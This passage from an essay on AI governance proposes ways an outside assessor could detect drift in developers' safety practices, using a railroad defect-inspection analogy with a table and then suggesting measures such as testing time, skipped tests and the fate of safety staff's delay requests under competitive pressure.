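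Even a real decline in safety might have nothing to do with cost. The assessor would also have to measure cost pressure and check whether safety fell most where the pressure was greatest. Suppose inspectors hide known defects on parked cars at three railroads, record what share the carmen find, and repeat the test two years later, after each railroad has cut staff at some yards but not at others. The inspectors could then check whether the share found fell more at the yards that cut staff.

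| Railroad | Defects found at yards that lost staff | Defects found at other yards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60%, then 60% | 60%, then 60% |
| B | 80%, then 60% | 80%, then 78% |
| C | 80%, then 60% | 80%, then 60% |

An inspector who came only for the second test, and only to the yards that had lost staff, would find the same 60 percent result at all three railroads. Railroad A's standard was low but steady. At Railroad B, checks got much worse only where the company cut staff, which is good evidence that the cuts caused the decline, provided those yards weren't already getting worse. At Railroad C, checks got worse everywhere. Either weaker training or an order from headquarters to hurry could explain that, so the assessor would need to compare Railroad C with railroads under less pressure.

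AI developers release many models, which an assessor could compare in place of rail yards. For each release, the assessor could record how many days testers had, how much computing power they could use and how many planned tests they skipped, then check whether these figures differed when the release closely followed a rival's. The assessor could also record each time safety staff asked for a delay and what the company decided. If these requests succeeded less often when rivals were close, that would be fairly direct evidence of competitive pressure. The number of requests matters too, because staff who expect the company to refuse may stop asking.

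The assessor would have to measure safeguards separately from overall risk. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the risk low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. A developer could therefore weaken its safeguards for a year and still get the same verdict of low risk. It could also keep its safeguards unchanged and get a worse verdict because its models had become more capable, which would be dangerous but would not be drift.

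The definitions also have to stay fixed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two danger thresholds and to the rules on redaction and review since the previous report. Some of these changes may be improvements, but an assessor who wants to detect drift should apply the old definitions as well as the new ones. Embedded assessors may also come to accept gradual changes, so having newcomers repeat some of the measurements would help.
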